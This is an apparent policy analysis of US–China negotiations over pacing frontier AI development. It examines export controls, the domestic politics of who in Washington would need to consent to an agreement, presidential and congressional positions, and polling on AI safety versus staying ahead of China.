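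The example also weakens the case for lengthening the lead before negotiating. At 80 percent, Washington would prefer the limit only if it put the chance of disaster above 37.5 percent, and a longer lead would raise that threshold. Scott Alexander's fictional supporter of a pause says that China has reason to stop the race because it is losing. The character is right about China's incentive but leaves out that the same facts make America less interested in stopping.

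The only case so far doesn't fit the simple version of either argument. When the two governments first discussed AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States had a comfortable lead, as NDTV points out, and DeepSeek had not yet surprised Western markets. If being far behind made a government eager for limits, Beijing should have proposed some then. Instead, its delegation protested against chip controls, and a week later China did not join the ministers in Seoul who promised to work on danger thresholds.

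### What the chip controls do

Beijing treats export controls as proof that American talk of safety means containment. The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI through the chips it needs. Treaty plans that count chips rest on the same idea, so Chinese critics have some reason to see the controls and the treaty plans as one project. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's personal essay as White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at an institute in Shenzhen, explained this by telling the Global Times that once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

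Defenders of the chip controls say the controls create the lead that makes a deal possible. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in international negotiations. They aren't sure that pacing AI development is worthwhile, but they want Washington to fund verification technology and prepare for diplomacy in case it is. Rhodium Group describes a blunter form of the argument, which it associates with Anthropic and many technology hawks. On this view, the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China at the same time, and controls would do that without Beijing's consent.

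Trump's policy has not consistently followed either view. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reports that around the turn of the year he allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Beijing turned these chips down to build up its own manufacturers, although Lawfare notes that they were better than the Chinese chips available.

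On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls with a rule that stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in data centres outside China. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips often reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. A week later the department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Scissors and Wong (2026) still accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published the same day.

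China had vowed in September to retaliate "resolutely" if America took further action against its companies. Yet the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new rule, and Bessent left claiming an agreement on military AI. So a major tightening of the controls didn't end contact, or even prevent a vague promise. It's much harder to tell whether it made Beijing less willing to accept a real limit, because nobody had offered it one.

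Two Rhodium Group scenarios suggest how much the controls matter. In one, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make. The last column below uses IFP's figures, at a little over 3 months for each doubling, and doesn't account for copying.

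| Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 if Trump bargains | Gap in 2030 with strict controls | What strict controls add to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | about 6 months |
| Grows fast | 3 times | 5 times | about 2 months |

This estimate is rough because it applies one group's rule of thumb to another group's ratios. Still, strict controls seem to add months to a lead, which is useful to a country that is seven months ahead but less than the two years at the top of Amodei's range.

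Whether to tighten controls then depends on how likely a deal was without them. Suppose the United States acting alone can delay dangerous abilities by 7 months, or by 10 months with tighter controls, and that an agreement with China would delay them by 24 months. If an agreement has a 20 percent chance without the new controls, the average delay is 10.4 months, and the controls lengthen it unless they cut that chance below about 3 percent. If an agreement has a 50 percent chance, the average delay is 15.5 months, and the controls shorten it if they cut the chance below about 39 percent. A hawk who thinks Beijing will never sign and an advocate of a deal who thinks it might well sign can therefore agree on every fact about chips and still recommend opposite policies.

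### Has either government offered a trade?

As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly offered to exchange export controls for limits on AI. The closest thing to an offer from the Chinese side came from a scholar, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. He told the reporter of the NDTV article that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and blacklistings. He also said that dialogue on sensitive technical issues requires mutual political trust first. He named a condition for cooperating but didn't say what China would do in return. He doesn't speak for the government, although his view fits what Chinese officials have said since Geneva.

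When Washington loosened its controls on the H200 chip, it asked for money in return. It could also have asked for a safety commitment, such as testing or incident reporting, but the published terms contain none. Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips suggests that it wouldn't have conceded much for them anyway. Chipmaking equipment would probably interest Beijing more, because it would help China make its own chips, and for the same reason American hawks would fight hardest to withhold it.

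China can also use rare earths to win concessions from the United States. It dominates the supply of these metals, which go into precision missiles and drones, and in 2025 it agreed to keep exporting them in return for lower tariffs. NDTV reports that Xi has also used them to block a rule that would have subjected many more Chinese companies to American sanctions. Because China can win such concessions with rare earths, it has little reason to limit its AI industry in exchange for them.

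Any trade would also have a timing problem, because Washington can't take back chips it has sold, while Beijing could quickly drop a limit it had agreed to. Renting out computing power would be easier to reverse, since American cloud companies could cut off Chinese customers if Beijing broke the agreement. They could also see roughly how much computing power each customer was using. The bargaining scenario in Rhodium Group's note already includes such renting, though as a commercial arrangement without safety terms. Beijing might well refuse, because it turned down the H200s to avoid depending on American chips, and renting would make it depend on American cloud companies too.

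## Who in Washington is refusing, and what could change that?

The model of two consents gave Washington a single limit, but the people behind that limit disagree. In the same week of September 2026, Bessent's team settled on an incident channel with Chinese officials and Kratsios rejected any pause at the Security Council. Anyone who wants to change Washington's position needs to know whose refusal can block an agreement.

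In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, parties and interest groups at the other, and can agree abroad only to what can pass at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that would pass at home the win-set. Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so a wide win-set makes a deal more likely. But a narrow one can help a leader bargain, because the leader can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions. Putnam added that leaders have preferences of their own and can refuse a deal that would have passed.

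Washington's limit is therefore the furthest that both the president and the people whose consent he needs would accept. Who those people are depends on the agreement. After the midterm elections of 3 November, *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, listed 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with a few seats unassigned. The last column assumes that every Democratic senator votes yes.

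| What the United States would adopt | Whose consent it needs | Republican senators needed |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement or an incident channel | The president | None |
| A law that limits AI developers | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | 5 |
| A treaty | The president and 67 senators | 12 |
| A law over the president's veto | Two thirds of both chambers | 12, plus 34 House Republicans |

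Trump can act alone on levels 1 and 2, and did so in September. Limits on private developers would be hard to sustain without a law or a treaty, and both need his support unless a large group of Republicans breaks with him. Until his term ends in January 2029, his view matters more than anyone else's at levels 4 and 5.

### What the president has said

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing appeared, reporters asked Trump whether the government should regulate AI more. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), on the conservative opinion site Townhall, quotes the less famous part of his answer, "we can put guardrails; we can do this and that". He then complained of "negative voices" who predicted things that wouldn't happen.

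He was harsher the next day, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. That month he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a speakerphone at a conference in Los Angeles that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

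*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that three days after the Republicans lost Congress, Trump told the CBS programme "60 Minutes" that he didn't "mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. Asked whether he would work with Democrats on a law to oversee AI, he said he definitely would, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, a Czech report on the transcript. During the Shenzhen summit, despite his speech against "globalist regulation", he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety and would work on it together.

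He had already said in September, before the election defeat, that "we can put guardrails", so this is probably not a change of mind caused by the defeat. His condition is still that China must not get ahead. Taken literally, that rules out a slowdown by America alone but allows one that holds both countries to the same pace. None of these remarks addresses a joint slowdown, though, so they show only that his stated objection wouldn't apply to it.

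Trump also seems to think of a guardrail as his own power over companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that in a September interview he offered his administration's ban on government contracts with Anthropic, which a federal judge had ruled illegal, as proof of US guardrails. On "60 Minutes" he said that officials had told the head of a big AI company to prepare for prison, after which the man "changed everything", but nobody has confirmed that story. Such a president can restrain a company overnight, but restraint that depends on one man is a poor basis for a promise to Beijing.

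### A cabinet divided over chips

Bessent has made the administration's fullest case for talking to China about AI. In his New York speech on 10 November, he said the SI Dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the United States and China. He wants both countries to show that competitors can manage risks together, and he didn't suggest that either should compete less.

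Although he is the official who most wants to talk to Beijing, he also wants to sell it less technology. That same month he complained that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, was taking too long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump, by contrast, put off tougher chip limits before flying to Shenzhen. When a reporter asked about the split, Trump explained, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

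Beijing therefore hears at least three positions. Bessent offers dialogue with tighter controls. Kratsios rejects any international constraint on AI, whatever China does. Trump will loosen or tighten controls depending on when the next summit is. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". She thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China.

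If Beijing wanted to propose a limit on AI, it could send the proposal to a tariff negotiator, but nobody in the cabinet has publicly claimed authority over AI development itself. This is a different obstacle from refusal.

### Companies that ask for rules

The AI company employees who want Washington to back international pacing published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that in September, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Microsoft published a code of conduct under which humans should control AI. The code doesn't commit Microsoft to slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although he said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

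Some of the firms that would lose most from a slowdown supply AI developers. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because slower building would mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials. Nvidia gains whenever anyone trains a bigger model.

Support from the developers widens the range of agreements the president could get approved at home, because the developers can no longer tell Congress that only outsiders want limits. But Beijing probably could not accept Amodei's package of pacing and export controls. Amodei is also poorly placed to persuade this White House. Trump mocked him as a "perfect little angel" in a post on 14 September.

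On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to SMARTmania, sets no consequences for companies that break it.

The accord arguably shows some willingness, since a president who had called the safety campaign a conspiracy two weeks earlier put his name to outside audits, which resemble the first step of Amodei's plan. But he vowed on the same day not to stifle the technology, and nothing in the accord slows a training run. He can also point to the accord whenever someone asks for a law. In talks with China, Washington can't promise that companies will keep a commitment they are free to abandon. The audits could still help at level 3 if the auditors developed tests that Chinese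 evaluators could also use.

So far the accord has mostly served as a substitute for regulation. How Trump responds to a bill that makes its terms compulsory will be better evidence of his intentions than the signing ceremony. If he meant what he told CBS, he should be able to sign such a bill.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which will let them schedule hearings and issue subpoenas. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules, and would ban superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on "Day 1" of the new Congress, and Casar agreed.

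They won't get either past Trump, who has declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts oversight first and gridlock on much of the rest, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. It rates bipartisan measures, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as more likely to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

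These proposals concern American companies and wouldn't oblige anyone to negotiate with Beijing. Former vice president Kamala Harris has come closer to the advocates' position. In mid-September she called for a responsible slowdown and an international agreement, including China, on dangerous uses and testing standards, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. That would be level 3 on the ladder, but she holds no office.

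Domestic rules could still matter abroad. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If Congress required such reports and had them sent to the executive branch as well, the incident channel would have the federal reporting rule it lacks.

On chips, however, the new majority may make agreement harder. The National Law Review lists export controls among the bipartisan measures most likely to pass, and Democrats are already investigating the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China. The MATCH Act, a bill from April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA is probably "a pretty big red line for China". The election has therefore made Congress friendlier to limits on AI but probably less willing to ease chip controls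 in exchange for Chinese limits. If Beijing insists on relief from export controls, the second change could outweigh the first.

### What voters say when China is in the question

American voters worry about AI, and how much China matters to them depends on how the question is worded. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the YouGov poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) ran in the same week of September. In the first, people put safety well above staying in the lead. In the second, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, though they also wanted development to slow down.

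Both results can be right, because many people want both stricter AI rules and an American lead over China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules in April even when the pollster, Change Research, warned that China might take the lead. In the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

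Other pollsters asked about particular measures. Data for Progress asked voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, as reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. For *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts about treaties. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about working with allies.

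| Question, in substance | Who answered, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 1,277 adults, September | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Does safe development or staying ahead of the world matter more? | The same | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
| Should the US develop AI faster than China? | 2,051 adults, September | Most say yes |
| Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | 2,702 registered voters, April | Majority for stricter rules |
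| Pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligence? | More than 1,300 likely voters, September | 68% for, 25% against |
| Work with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI? | Voters in competitive states and districts, July | Two thirds of both parties in nearly all of them |
| Coordinate with allies on AI standards? | 1,007 likely voters, June | 55% for, 26% against |

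Two of these polls are weaker evidence. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and its question described a bill without giving the strongest argument against it. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation and recruited its sample from online volunteers, although it paired most of its questions with an objection. Its respondents supported international coordination less than almost anything else it asked about, and 72 percent of Republicans favoured controls on AI exports to adversaries, compared with 49 percent who favoured coordination with allies.

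Republican voters matter most, since the president and the missing senators answer to them. In a mid-September Public First survey for Politico, 44 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause in developing more advanced AI, and 40 percent favoured carrying on. But nearly half of his voters also said the United States shouldn't give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats.

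None of these questions describes what coordination advocates propose, a slowdown that China also accepts and that inspectors check. The closest evidence on trust is old. In a 2024 poll by the conservative group America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. A pollster could fill the gap cheaply by asking three random groups about the same limit. The first would be told that it binds only America, the second that China has also promised to follow it, and the third that inspectors would check China's promise. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much of the opposition to a slowdown is opposition to slowing down alone.

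Public opinion has had little effect so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but the accord he signed is voluntary. Voters punished his party in November for many reasons. In an NBC News exit poll, 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but much of that concern is anger about local data centres, which a treaty with China wouldn't address.

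### "China will never slow down"

American opponents of pacing often treat Chinese refusal as a fact. Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails", which is wrong, since Chinese regulators test models before release. In the September interview he had also said that "President Xi is the guardrail", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If Xi is the guardrail, China could slow its developers faster than America could, because he doesn't need 60 Senate votes to act.

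It's unclear whether he would. Beijing has never proposed a limit, and its spokesman avoided the question in September. That record supports the weaker claim that China has shown no sign of slowing down and that Washington couldn't yet be sure of catching it if it cheated. This is a good reason to insist on inspection. But "never" is a prediction about an offer nobody has made. An American politician loses nothing by getting it wrong, so by the standard hawks apply to Beijing's statements, it should carry little weight.

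The claim is also more persuasive to people who mistakenly believe that China is ahead in AI, because any delay then sounds reckless. In a late June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 41 percent of women and 31 percent of men said that China was more advanced in AI, while 7 percent of women and 18 percent of men said the United States was.

### If Beijing made the offer in public

If China publicly proposed equal limits with inspection and asked for nothing on chips, Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause would disappear, and so would Trump's fear of a deep second place. Kratsios might still object to global control, hawks who expect cheating would argue about the inspectors instead, and those who believe first place would be decisive would still want to race. These people all give the same answer now, and the offer would show which of them would still refuse. If Washington refused, that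 would be the first direct evidence that it is the obstacle at level 5.

A public Chinese proposal could also backfire. Trump already says that China is the only one pleased by the campaign against AI, and a Chinese proposal would let him accuse every senator who supports it of helping Beijing. Xi could lower that risk by making the offer privately first, so that Trump could announce it as his own achievement, and going public only if Trump refused.

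American opponents of a cap on future AI models could also quote the Carolina Principles. Townhall reports that in August the administration got every G20 member, including China, to endorse this non-binding text, which urges governments to avoid new AI regulators and to limit new rules to demonstrated harms. A cap on models that don't exist yet would address a harm that nobody has demonstrated. If Beijing backed a cap, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind or admit that it hadn't meant much by endorsing the principles.

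The offer would be easier to accept before the new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship after that, and that time to preserve the current calm is running out. The Miami summit falls a few weeks before Democratic committee chairs can start calling officials to explain each chip sale to China.
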